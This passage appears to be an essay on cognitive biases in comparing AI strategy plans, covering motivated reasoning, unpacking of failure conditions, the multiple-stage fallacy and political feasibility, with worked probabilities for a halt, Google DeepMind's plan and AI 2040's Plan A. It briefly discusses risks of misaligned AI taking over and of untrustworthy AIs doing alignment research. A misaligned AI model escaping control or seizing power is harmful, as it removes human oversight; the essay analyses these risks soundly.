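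The least informed students showed much less of this. Taber and Lodge suggest that they lacked the motive and the knowledge to argue against opposing views. If the same is true of AI, a strategist who has read every paper on verification or alignment may be better able than a newcomer to dismiss the inconvenient ones. But *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), cites some studies in which better reasoners were less biased and others in which they used their skill to defend what they already thought.

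### How large the effect is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. People tended to judge information more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280). The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

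A correlation of 0.245 accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's judgments. That is enough to sway a debate, but the quality of the evidence can still matter a lot. The correlation among students in the death penalty experiment was unusually high, at 0.643. The average was lower in the nine unpublished studies (0.139) than in the published ones (0.266), so the published studies may make the bias look stronger than it is.

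People readily notice this bias in others. Ditto and colleagues also report a survey of 951 visitors to a psychology website, in which Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. A pause supporter who suspects racers of motivated reasoning is probably right about some of them, but should expect racers to suspect pause supporters of the same thing, with about as much justification.

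### Whether confidence really grows

The last step in the process is the least certain. After the death penalty students read one study on each side, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. For decades, people have cited this as proof that balanced evidence makes opposing sides disagree more.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment online and describe the results in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). Their 118 participants rated the studies much as the Stanford students had. Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Both groups also said their views had become more extreme.

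But the original experiment had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of evidence and compared their views at the end. People moved towards the evidence, whichever side they had started on. Among those with moderate views, each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. Liberals, moderates and conservatives showed no sign of a backlash.

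Earlier replications had pointed the same way. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarisation in the changes people reported. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that real polarisation after mixed evidence is infrequent. Taber and Lodge are the main exception. They measured students' attitudes on a six-question scale before and after the students read arguments, and found that well-informed students and those with strong views became more extreme. But they had no comparison group that read nothing, so it is hard to know how much of the change the arguments caused.

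So people reliably criticise unwelcome evidence more, and usually still let it move them a little. For the two readers of AI reports, the greater danger may be in what they never look for. The racer who finds a flaw in the inspection report may still come away slightly more hopeful about inspections. He will not become less hopeful about the training method because of a flaw in an appendix that he hasn't opened. (A long list of flaws can also make failure seem likelier just by being long, which is a separate effect.)

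### The case for doubting unwelcome evidence

People have good reason to look harder at surprising evidence, because it is more likely to be wrong. If a bathroom scale shows that someone has lost ten kilos overnight, they should check the scale.

A little arithmetic makes the reasoning exact. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that hidden data centres would escape inspectors. She thinks half of all reports on the subject are sound and reach the right answer, while the other half are flawed and equally likely to reach either answer. She can't tell from the text which kind she is reading. By her estimate, a report has a 70% chance of saying that inspectors would fail and a 30% chance of saying that they would succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the following:

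| The report concludes that inspectors would | Chance that the report is flawed | Her confidence afterwards that they would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 36% | 96% |
| Succeed | 83% | 75% |

A reader might think a report that contradicts her view is more than twice as likely to be flawed as one that supports it, although the two might have used identical methods. An experimenter would record this as biased assimilation, even though the reader doesn't want either conclusion to be true and has made no mistake.

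Jonathan Koehler made a similar argument in 1993, after finding that scientists rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs. He thought this might be defensible on Bayesian grounds. Alan Gerber and Donald Green pointed out in 1999 that people can rate evidence poorly and still shift their beliefs towards it. The reader in the example does this when the report she distrusts moves her from 90% to 75%. Reading one report of each kind returns her to 90%. Her judgments resemble those of the people in Guess and Coppock's experiments, who rated the opposing study lower but were still open to persuasion.

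Even polarisation can sometimes be rational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of two people who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is better. The same evidence moves their beliefs in opposite directions because they disagree about another fact that affects how to interpret it. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

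Jern and colleagues apply this to the students in the death penalty experiment. Suppose the students believed that researchers tend to find what they expect, and that most researchers disagreed with the students' own views. A supporter of the death penalty would then learn little from a study that found no deterrence, since researchers would have been inclined to find none, and a lot from one that found deterrence despite that inclination. An opponent who thought that most researchers favoured the death penalty would learn more from the study that found no deterrence.

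AI strategists often disagree in this way about whom to trust. A pause supporter may think that companies publish mostly reassuring safety results, and so discount a reassuring result and give an alarming one great weight. A racer may think that safety researchers get attention by alarming people, and so discount the alarming result. After reading the same two papers, they could disagree more than before, with each reasoning correctly from their beliefs about the sources. Arguing about how companies and researchers choose what to publish would then be more useful than arguing about either paper.

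It is less clear that real people polarise for such good reasons. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated an experiment by Jern's team, using 314 American adults. They read about a patient with one of two types of disease, learned which type was more common, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the details made the result pointing to the more common type more credible, so a perfect reasoner who began 65% sure of that type should have ended 83% sure.

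In that condition, 44.8% of participants became more confident, compared with 30.5% in a control group whose evidence should not have affected their confidence. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups. Participants polarised less than they should have, and they had no reason to prefer either disease. If this is true of people generally, rational inference is not a safe explanation for strong polarisation elsewhere.

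### Telling bias from sound belief

In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed the meta-analysis. They argued that the experiments had not measured an irrational bias, and that it is incoherent to talk of bias without a standard of accuracy. They also thought the researchers' choice of topics had hidden differences between liberals and conservatives.

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) replies that revising a belief is different from judging the quality of evidence. Bayes' rule describes how to combine a prior belief with new evidence, but not how to judge how good that evidence is. Someone who judged quality only by whether the conclusion fitted their beliefs would never learn that they were wrong. For this reason, the meta-analysis had left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions afterwards. The reply adds that most scientists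 and ordinary people regard the results as bias, but this is weaker support because most people could be mistaken about what is rational.

The reader in the example had to use the reports' conclusions as a clue because she could not see which reports were flawed. She has less reason to do this when she can see more of the method. Believing that inspections will fail gives her a reason to suspect a hidden mistake in a report that says otherwise, but not to rate its visible sample size any lower. Koehler's results fit this fairly well, since the scientists' beliefs influenced their overall ratings of quality more than their answers to specific questions, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. Also, 27 of the 51 experiments in the meta-analysis varied the source of the information, for example by changing which party supported a policy, and a party's support is itself a clue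 to what a policy will do.

People tend to believe what they would like to be true, which makes it hard to separate bias from a well-founded belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise this difficulty about the usual experiments in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. An experiment that compares Democrats with Republicans compares people who differ in both their wishes and their beliefs. It would be more revealing to study someone whose wishes and beliefs conflict, such as an AI researcher who wants a pause but is sure it would collapse. If she were given a report concluding that inspections would work, she would go through the appendix line by line if her beliefs determined how hard she looked, but would be satisfied with the summary if her wishes did.

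The saliva test comes close to this, and Ditto cites it among the experiments that made people's prior beliefs equal, so that they differed in their hopes but not their expectations. In a 2024 experiment by Jared Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants instead said separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study, and only some of them knew its results. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgments. Hutmacher and colleagues see this as a first step, since people may believe a policy works partly because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

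As with burdens of proof, a simpler check is whether people apply the same standard to each plan. Someone who favors racing to align and rejects an inspection study because it covered only a few sites should have been equally critical of the last alignment result that covered only a few models.

A person can also check their own reading. Before the reader in the example opens a report, she expects a 70% chance of ending at 96% and a 30% chance of ending at 75%. With unrounded figures, these average exactly 90%, where she started. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule can expect new evidence to change their view, but not in a particular direction on average. Someone who knows in advance that a month of reading about pause plans will leave them more opposed to pausing should either be more opposed already or read differently.

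None of these checks shows whether she deserved to be 90% sure. If she reached that figure by opening six arguments that supported her view for every two that opposed it, her scepticism about the next report is only as justified as that selection. Hutmacher and colleagues add that biased evaluation can be a problem for society even if it is rational for each person, because people who read the same evidence differently struggle to settle disagreements by argument.

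### When one-sided advocates help

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a more optimistic view in 2011, arguing that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On this view, it is efficient for people to look for arguments for their own side and leave the flaws to opponents, who have more incentive to find them. People are lazy about their own arguments but fairly demanding about other people's, so a group that talks things through can reach a better conclusion than its members would alone.

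Their evidence includes a logic puzzle called the selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people look for cards that could confirm the rule and overlook one that could disprove it. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If debates about AI worked like this, each camp could safely examine the others' plans more closely than its own, because every plan would have critics and someone who listened to all of them would hear about most of the flaws.

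Unlike AI strategy, the puzzle has a right answer, and a student who sees it can usually convince the others in a few minutes. Nobody can show that quickly that a treaty would hold for twenty years. The students also wanted the same thing, whereas some people in the AI debate have money or careers that depend on the result. Finally, everyone in a small group hears the objections, but supporters of a pause or engineers at an AI company who talk mostly to one another may just collect more reasons for what they already think.

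The critics also have to be roughly matched. If one camp has ten times as many researchers, the other camps' plans will get ten times the scrutiny, and an observer who counts objections will be misled. Some flaws may go uncriticized. A gradual handoff and a race to align can both depend on AI systems doing much of the alignment research. If supporters of those two plans argued only with each other, neither side would have much reason to ask whether the AIs could be trusted with that work. Including a pause supporter in the discussion would help because they would raise the question immediately.

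Advocacy therefore works best when someone other than the advocates hears every side and then decides. It works poorly when one person chooses between plans alone. That person has to come up with the opposing arguments too, perhaps with an exercise such as deliberately considering the opposite.

### What is known about AI strategists

No published experiment appears to measure motivated scepticism among people who work on AI strategy. Researchers could design one fairly easily. They could write a report on detecting hidden data centres and another on a new alignment technique, each in two versions with the same methods but opposite results. They could then ask supporters of each strategy what they believed and what they hoped for, assign them the reports at random, and count the flaws each person found. Recruiting enough strategists might be the hardest part.

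Until somebody does this, the case for bias among strategists rests on analogy with other experts. The analogy is reasonable, since Koehler's scientists were biased despite their expertise, and Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which clinical psychologists preferred information that supported their diagnoses. But the analogy gives no reason to think that one camp is more biased than another.

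In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk about how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon and worried that a rival would deploy something dangerous first. This is close to a race-to-align plan. When he published the talk, he added a note saying that his attitude to the risks had been "way too blasé". He thought there was something like a 10–20% chance that AI would take over if companies followed this sort of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that much risk on the world.

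He gave two main reasons for having lost sight of this. His own estimate had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with far more pessimistic people, and had got used to making the case that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. He still expected the world to do something even riskier, and thought it worth pushing developers towards a plan at least as good as his. But he now thought that people worried about AI takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the risk down to about 1%.

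His estimate of the risk may have been sound throughout, but his sense of how much risk was too much had slipped. Arguing with pessimists didn't correct this, because they were arguing about whether the risk was 15% or 80%. He says he realised the error mostly by talking to his colleagues Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes. Barnes was working on safety standards for AI companies, so she had reason to ask whether his plan would meet one.

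## How counting a plan's steps changes its apparent chance of failure

Someone who has spent years collecting flaws in a rival plan has a long list, and its length affects people's estimates of the plan's chance of failure separately from what is on it. Suppose a company intends to use today's AI systems to help align the next ones. The plan sounds manageable when summarised like that, but the same plan sounds close to hopeless when written out as eight things that all have to go right.

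### Failures that nobody lists

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the standard demonstration, a 1978 experiment by the same psychologists. They gave 93 students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. It had six branches for the reasons a car might not start, such as battery or fuel trouble, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students divided 100 failures among the branches and put 7.8 under "other".

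Another 29 students saw the tree without its branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put 46.8 failures under "other", but they put 14 there and assigned the rest to the battery, fuel and engine. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, putting 21.5 there when their colleagues' answers implied 44.1. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions but still did not fully correct for them.

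The experimenters also varied the amount of detail within the branches. According to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), extra detail had relatively little effect, but showing one branch as two made it seem more important. A critic of a pause would therefore gain little by writing three more pages about verification. Splitting "verification fails" into "hidden data centres" and "smuggled chips", and asking for a number for each, would probably be more effective.

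### Why the parts outweigh the whole

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers an explanation. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, called its support, against the support for the alternative A:

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

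Splitting a hypothesis H into named cases, called unpacking, can raise its support, s(H), and in the original theory never lowers it. Suppose "the treaty collapses" has a support of 2 and "the treaty holds" has 3, so the judged probability of collapse is 40%. A critic then names a hostile new president, a secret data centre and a border war as possible causes of collapse, which raises its support to 4 and its judged probability to 4/7, or 57%. If a defender then unpacks the ways the treaty could hold, and support for that doubles to 6, the judged probability of collapse returns to 40%.

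The effect can be large among professionals. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain. Half judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50%. The other half's list also named three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. They gave those three and the remainder a total of 69%. In another test, 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The average answers for the four outcomes added up to 164% instead of 100%. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' answers added up to 99%.

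Random error might explain much of this, even if descriptions play no special role. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) models people as recalling past cases and sometimes misreading them. If they misread 5% of cases in each direction, a failure with a true chance of 30% looks like 32%. If that failure is split into six parts of 5% each, every part looks like 9.5% and the total is 57%. When there are only two possibilities, the errors cancel in the total, as they did for the medical students.

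Later experiments found that naming examples does not always raise an estimate. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. The average answer was 56.2% with no examples and 57.3% with a typical one, such as tarantulas. With a poor example, such as horses, it fell to 44.6%. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. They proposed that people think of a category through a few examples, and that weak examples can displace the better ones people would have thought of themselves.

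People also gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied, in four experiments with 1,115 participants reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai. For example, a trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" seemed more likely than one to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

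These participants gave one number for a whole category. Unpacking raises the total more reliably when people estimate each part separately and someone adds up the answers, although Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, report conditions in which even separate estimates add up to less than 100%. A critic who mentions a few far-fetched ways for a treaty to fail may accidentally make it look safer, but asking for a separate probability for each of twelve ways will usually make the treaty look almost certain to fail.

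### Stories that seem too likely

People tend to make the opposite mistake with stories. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right because relations are suspended whenever both events happen. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

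The added detail raised the estimate here because the invasion gave a reason for the break. A scenario such as *AI 2040* could seem more likely in the same way, because each event in it gives the reader a reason to expect the next. A reader absorbed in the story could easily forget how unlikely *AI 2040* says it is.

So a plan can look strong when a supporter tells it as a story and weak when an opponent asks for a probability at every step.

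### What the arithmetic allows

Suppose a plan needs eight conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If they all hold or fail together, the chance is 90%. The chance is lowest if no two conditions can fail together, because the eight 10% chances of failure then add up to 80%, leaving a 20% chance that all eight hold.

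Suppose a plan has three routes to success, each with a 40% chance of working, and needs only one. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the plan has about a 78% chance of success.

| How the parts are related | Needs all eight conditions, 90% each | Needs one of three routes, 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| They fail together | 90% | 40% |
| Independent | 43% | 78% |
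| They overlap as little as possible | 20% | 100% |

In the last row, the eight conditions fail on separate occasions and the three routes succeed on separate occasions, as far as their probabilities allow. Dependence helps a plan that needs everything to go right and hurts one that relies on backups. The Browns Ferry nuclear reactor in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were designed to be independent. Slovic and colleagues note that one fire damaged all five because their control cables were too close together.

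A critic can exploit step counting without making an arithmetic error. A supporter of racing could list eight conditions for a treaty and get a 43% chance of success, then describe racing as three lines of defence, such as safer training, monitoring and a slowdown near the end, and get 78%. A pause supporter could do the reverse, listing eight conditions for the company's plan and describing a treaty, national laws and chip controls as three routes to a halt. Both would probably believe they had been careful, because they had multiplied correctly.

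### Eight conditions for Google DeepMind, and eight for a halt

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens (2026) criticises plans that depend on a single chain of steps. He wants plans with several actions that rely on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. His main example of a chain is Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, which he thought was the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions and writes that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. He drafted the essay soon after the plan appeared and says he is unsure how companies' plans have changed since.

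Dickens reads *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as saying that its preferred strategy, an off switch and a halt, depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding, though he concedes that the paper does not put it quite like that. He refers readers to the paper for the conditions and includes a flowchart of several plans, which he calls a quick attempt, but he does not break a halt down in the text as he does Google's plan. The right-hand column below lists conditions for a halt, one for each of the eight he gives for Google's plan.

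| Google DeepMind's plan, after Dickens | A halt, at the same level of detail |
|---|---|
| AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | Governments adopt the halt before anyone builds a dangerous system |
| There is time to develop safeguards once stronger abilities appear | Every country that could build one takes part, or the others can stop it |
| Someone can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Someone can tell which research and computing power to restrict |
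| Tests can reveal dangerous abilities | Inspectors can find hidden data centres |
| The AIs that help with alignment are aligned, or misalignment is easy to spot, or they need not be aligned | Governments keep enforcing the halt, or replace it if it lapses |
| The company spends enough computing power on alignment | Governments fund enough alignment research in the meantime |
| AI useful enough to solve alignment does not threaten human survival | Enforcement does not lead to a major war or lasting tyranny |
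| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Researchers can solve alignment using only the systems the halt permits |

Dickens says that Google's plan depends on many more conditions than the eight he lists. A halt also depends on further conditions, such as governments recognising when it is safe to resume and not resuming earlier. Counting conditions gives no reason to prefer either plan, because both lists can always be extended.

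A halt can still look simpler if people stop counting its conditions early. If success means that nobody builds superintelligence for twenty years, the halt does not need the last condition in its column and may not need the sixth. But Google's list goes as far as solving alignment. A fair comparison would either count the conditions for both plans up to solving alignment or ask how likely each plan is to prevent a catastrophe by the same date.

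The claim that any one failure ruins the whole plan is also too strong for both columns. If AI made an unexpected jump, Google might notice and stop. If a halt collapsed after fifteen years, researchers would still have had those years. Some of Google's conditions also overlap, since a predictable pace makes it more likely that there will be time for safeguards. Dickens acknowledges some of the plan's breadth, pointing to the three alternatives in the fifth condition and to the plan's second line of defence, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

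In a footnote, Dickens says the real aim is the highest joint probability, and that plans with fewer conditions generally have a higher one. That is true if the conditions are similar in scope. "Governments keep enforcing the halt" is one condition, but over thirty years it might cover seven American presidential elections and several changes of leadership in China. A halt may well be the better plan, but the case for it would have to rest on how likely its conditions are and how much good a partial success would do.

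His advice that companies should say what they will do if a step fails does not depend on this comparison, but it does require backup plans that can be pursued together. A reader of the essay suggested publishing stories about well-behaved AIs for later systems to train on, which might do little but would not interfere with any other strategy. A halt and a race do interfere with each other, because a country cannot build up a lead to use for safety while honouring a treaty that forbids the lead.

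### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distrusts this method and coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver named six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

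Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes several mistakes that can produce such a low number. A forecaster may forget that each stage's probability should assume all the earlier stages went well, or may remember but adjust too little. A stage may also be avoidable, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had counted as the sixth stage. People also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can push the answer as low as they like by adding stages.

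Estimating each condition's chance on the assumption that the earlier ones held can greatly change the result. Suppose there is an even chance that governments take AI seriously. If they do, all eight conditions of a halt are certain to hold, and if they don't, each has an independent 80% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is 58%, rather than the 43% it would be if they were independent. After the first seven have held, governments are probably taking AI seriously, so the eighth has about a 97% chance. Earlier successes can also lower a later condition's chance. For example, inspectors powerful enough to find every hidden data centre might be harder to prevent from becoming tyrants.

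A preference for middling probabilities can make a plan with many steps look more likely to fail, even when the estimator has no motive to skew the result. In the model from *Surprisingly Rational*, a 5% rate of misreading turns a true probability of 98% into an estimate of about 93%. Eight independent conditions, each 98% likely, have an 85% chance of all holding, but someone who multiplied the noisy estimates would get 57%.

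Multiplying the steps' probabilities is still valid, because the probability that A, B and C all happen is exactly the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given both. The blogger Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), describes Yudkowsky's post as identifying "a way to screw up predictive modeling". That is a fair description of the mistakes, and a much narrower complaint than rejecting the method. Trump's surprising nomination is also only one case, so it is weak evidence that the method usually gives answers that are too low. Arbital acknowledges that a low estimate for Trump in advance may have been reasonable.

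Yudkowsky recommends not reasoning this way at all. But a person who gives only an overall estimate can miss causes of failure, like the students who hardly noticed that half the causes were missing from the shortened fault tree. The fallacy can also arise from listing the ways a plan could fail. Someone who names eight independent ways for a plan to end in disaster and gives each a 10% chance gets a 57% chance of disaster, which is the 43% calculation expressed as a chance of disaster. A person who rejects long lists when sceptics use them to argue that AI takeover is unlikely should be equally wary of them when pause supporters use them against Google.

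### Comparing plans at equal detail

Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to break broad categories into their parts and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. People comparing AI plans could do the same.

1. Choose one outcome and one date for every plan, such as no catastrophe by 2060 from AI or from the plan itself.
2. Write down an overall estimate for each plan before listing anything.
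3. Break every plan down to the same number of levels, with conditions of roughly similar size. Where a condition has an alternative, put it on the list as well.
4. Estimate the conditions in order, assuming each time that the earlier ones have held.
5. Estimate the chance that the plan fails for a reason nobody has named, even though every condition holds.
6. Estimate the chance of a good outcome if some condition fails.

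Let c be the chance that all the named conditions hold, r the chance of an unnamed failure even then, and a the chance of a good outcome when some condition does not hold. The overall chance of success is

c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a.

With the 58% from the halt example, a 20% chance of an unnamed failure and a 25% chance that things turn out well anyway (a), the chance of a good outcome is about 57%. If a were zero, as Dickens's claim about Google's plan implies, it would be 47%. Someone who assumes a is zero for a company's plan and 25% for a halt adds ten percentage points to the halt's chance, and needs a reason for the difference.

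The value of r is the hardest to estimate because it covers what the assessor has not thought of. The mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, so a first guess at r is likely to be too low. A larger r may be fair for a plan that depends on institutions or machines unlike any that exist, but every plan here depends on some of these.

When the result differs from the overall estimate in step 2, either could be wrong. The assessor may have overlooked a failure at first, or may have answered a long list of questions too cautiously. It helps to merge some conditions, split others and repeat the estimates. If that changes which plan looks best, the ranking depended on how the assessor wrote the list.

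## How political feasibility is assumed for one plan and denied to another

Every plan has at least one political condition, because somebody with power has to carry it out. People often assume this condition will be met for a plan they like but treat it as a fatal flaw in a plan they don't. Supporters of a treaty ask how well it would work if the US and China honoured it, while opponents ask whether the two countries would ever sign it. Both questions are sensible, but comparing two plans requires asking both questions about each.

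### Fiat and the nirvana fallacy

Student debaters have a convention for separating the question of whether a plan would be adopted from whether it would work. In policy debate, a form popular in American schools and colleges, one team argues that the government should adopt some plan. Most debates would end early if the team also had to show that Congress would pass the plan, so debaters let the team assume that it is adopted. They call this assumption fiat, from the Latin for "let it be done". The team must still show that the plan would work. For example, it can assume that two governments sign a border treaty, but not that smugglers will obey it.

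Assuming by fiat that a plan will be adopted is useful for deciding what a government should do, but much less useful to a campaigner with one year's funding, who needs to know whether anyone will listen.

In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized economists who found a fault in a real market, compared that market with an ideal arrangement, and concluded that the government should step in, without asking how well a real government would do the job. He called this the nirvana approach, and most people now call it the nirvana fallacy. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

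Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that anyone who assumes shopkeepers are selfish should assume the same of the officials who regulate them. People may still behave differently under different institutions, but only because the rules and incentives differ. For example, an AI executive might well be more careful under a treaty because inspectors were watching. But an analyst who assumes, without giving a reason, that the executive is greedy and the inspector is incorruptible has decided the result in advance.

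### Ideal treaties and ideal laboratories

A pause supporter commits the fallacy by comparing an ideal treaty with real laboratories. The supporter assumes that companies will cut corners because rivals are close behind, but that governments will enforce a halt for thirty years without cheating or losing interest. The officials running the halt would also face pressure, from voters who wanted cures and generals who wanted weapons.

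A supporter of racing can make the opposite mistake by comparing ideal laboratories with real diplomacy. He may cite a long list of broken arms treaties to doubt that a pause would hold, yet expect the leading company to recognise when its systems are becoming dangerous, stop in time, and use its lead to work on safety while investors and competitors wait.

The AI researcher Katja Grace gave an early account of this second mistake in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. It opens with a caricature of conversations she had heard over the years. Some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI to prevent it. After 15 years, they give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI from being built, they reply that they may be arrogant, but they aren't delusional enough to think they could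 coordinate that many people.

Grace pointed out that societies have slowed or abandoned many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified crops and human cloning. She also thought people could do a good deal to slow AI without a global treaty. Her examples are good evidence that restraint sometimes happens, but weaker evidence about AI, because no government thought that giving up cloning would weaken its international standing.

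### When an unlikely plan is worth attempting

Both questions fit into one formula. Let a be the adoption probability, the chance that the actors a plan needs will carry it out. Let s be its conditional success, the chance that it ends well if they do. Let r be the chance of a good outcome if people try to get the plan adopted and fail. The chance of a good outcome from pursuing the plan is then

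a·s + (1 − a)·r.

Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 0.40 if nobody pursued the plan. The plan has a 10% chance of adoption and an 85% chance of ending well if adopted. Let r be the chance of a good outcome if the plan is pursued but not adopted. If a failed attempt does no harm, r is also 0.40, and pursuing the plan gives a total chance of 0.085 + 0.36 = 0.445. If a failed attempt lowers r to 0.35, the total is 0.085 + 0.315 = 0.40, the same as not trying.

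The 0.40 and 0.35 are illustrative. The 0.10 and 0.85 are close to figures that people behind *AI 2040* have given for Plan A, although the 0.85 is on the optimistic side.

A low chance of adoption is therefore not enough reason to reject a plan. It lowers the amount of harm a failed attempt can do before the attempt stops being worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, that amount is about 11 percentage points if the chance of adoption is 20%, 5 points if it is 10%, and 1.4 points if it is 3%.

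A failed attempt at a treaty could do harm if careful companies slowed down in anticipation while careless ones caught up, or if the collapse of the talks left both governments more suspicious. It could also do good. The AI Futures Project's short summary for policymakers recommends tracking AI chips, researching ways to verify an agreement and hiring more AI experts into government. If those steps help even without a treaty, r could be higher than 0.40, in which case the attempt would be worthwhile whatever the treaty's chance of adoption.

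The values of a and s have to describe the same plan. Adding total transparency and perfect inspections to a treaty makes it more likely to work but less likely to be signed. An advocate who takes s from the strict version and a from a looser one will make the plan look better than either version is.

### What the *AI 2040* figures measure

*AI 2040* uses fiat openly. The AI Futures Project describes carrying out Plan A as a recommendation and the effects as predictions. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* says more bluntly that America is wise "by narrative fiat" but its rivals have to behave believably. The project's launch post adds that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for".

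People easily confuse the several probabilities given for Plan A. Most come from *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland's supplement to the scenario he co-wrote, which Hamamoto (2026) describes in detail in *What Is AI 2040?*. Others come from the summary of Kokotajlo's July interview (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) and from a critique by the newsletter writer Dave Friedman (*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*).

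| Figure | What it measures | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3–15% | Plan A happens | Range across five authors |
| 5–20% | Plan A "or something like it" happens | The authors, as reported in July |
| About 15% | Total catastrophe, given Plan A | Kokotajlo |
| 28% | Misaligned AI takes over, if countries attempt Plan A from early 2029 | Lifland's median |
| 19–30% | Misaligned AI takes over, given Plan A | Range across individual authors |
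| About 48% | The deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years | The authors' analysis, as Friedman cites it |
| About 50% | The deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 | The project's rounder figure |

The two adoption ranges differ at least partly because "something like it" includes looser deals than Plan A itself, so its probability should be higher. Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind, since Lawfare advertised an interview about why he had changed his estimate of adoption. The 3–15% range is better for Plan A itself because it appears beside the supplement's definitions and success rates. Anyone using 5–20% should probably assume a lower s, since looser deals would give less protection.

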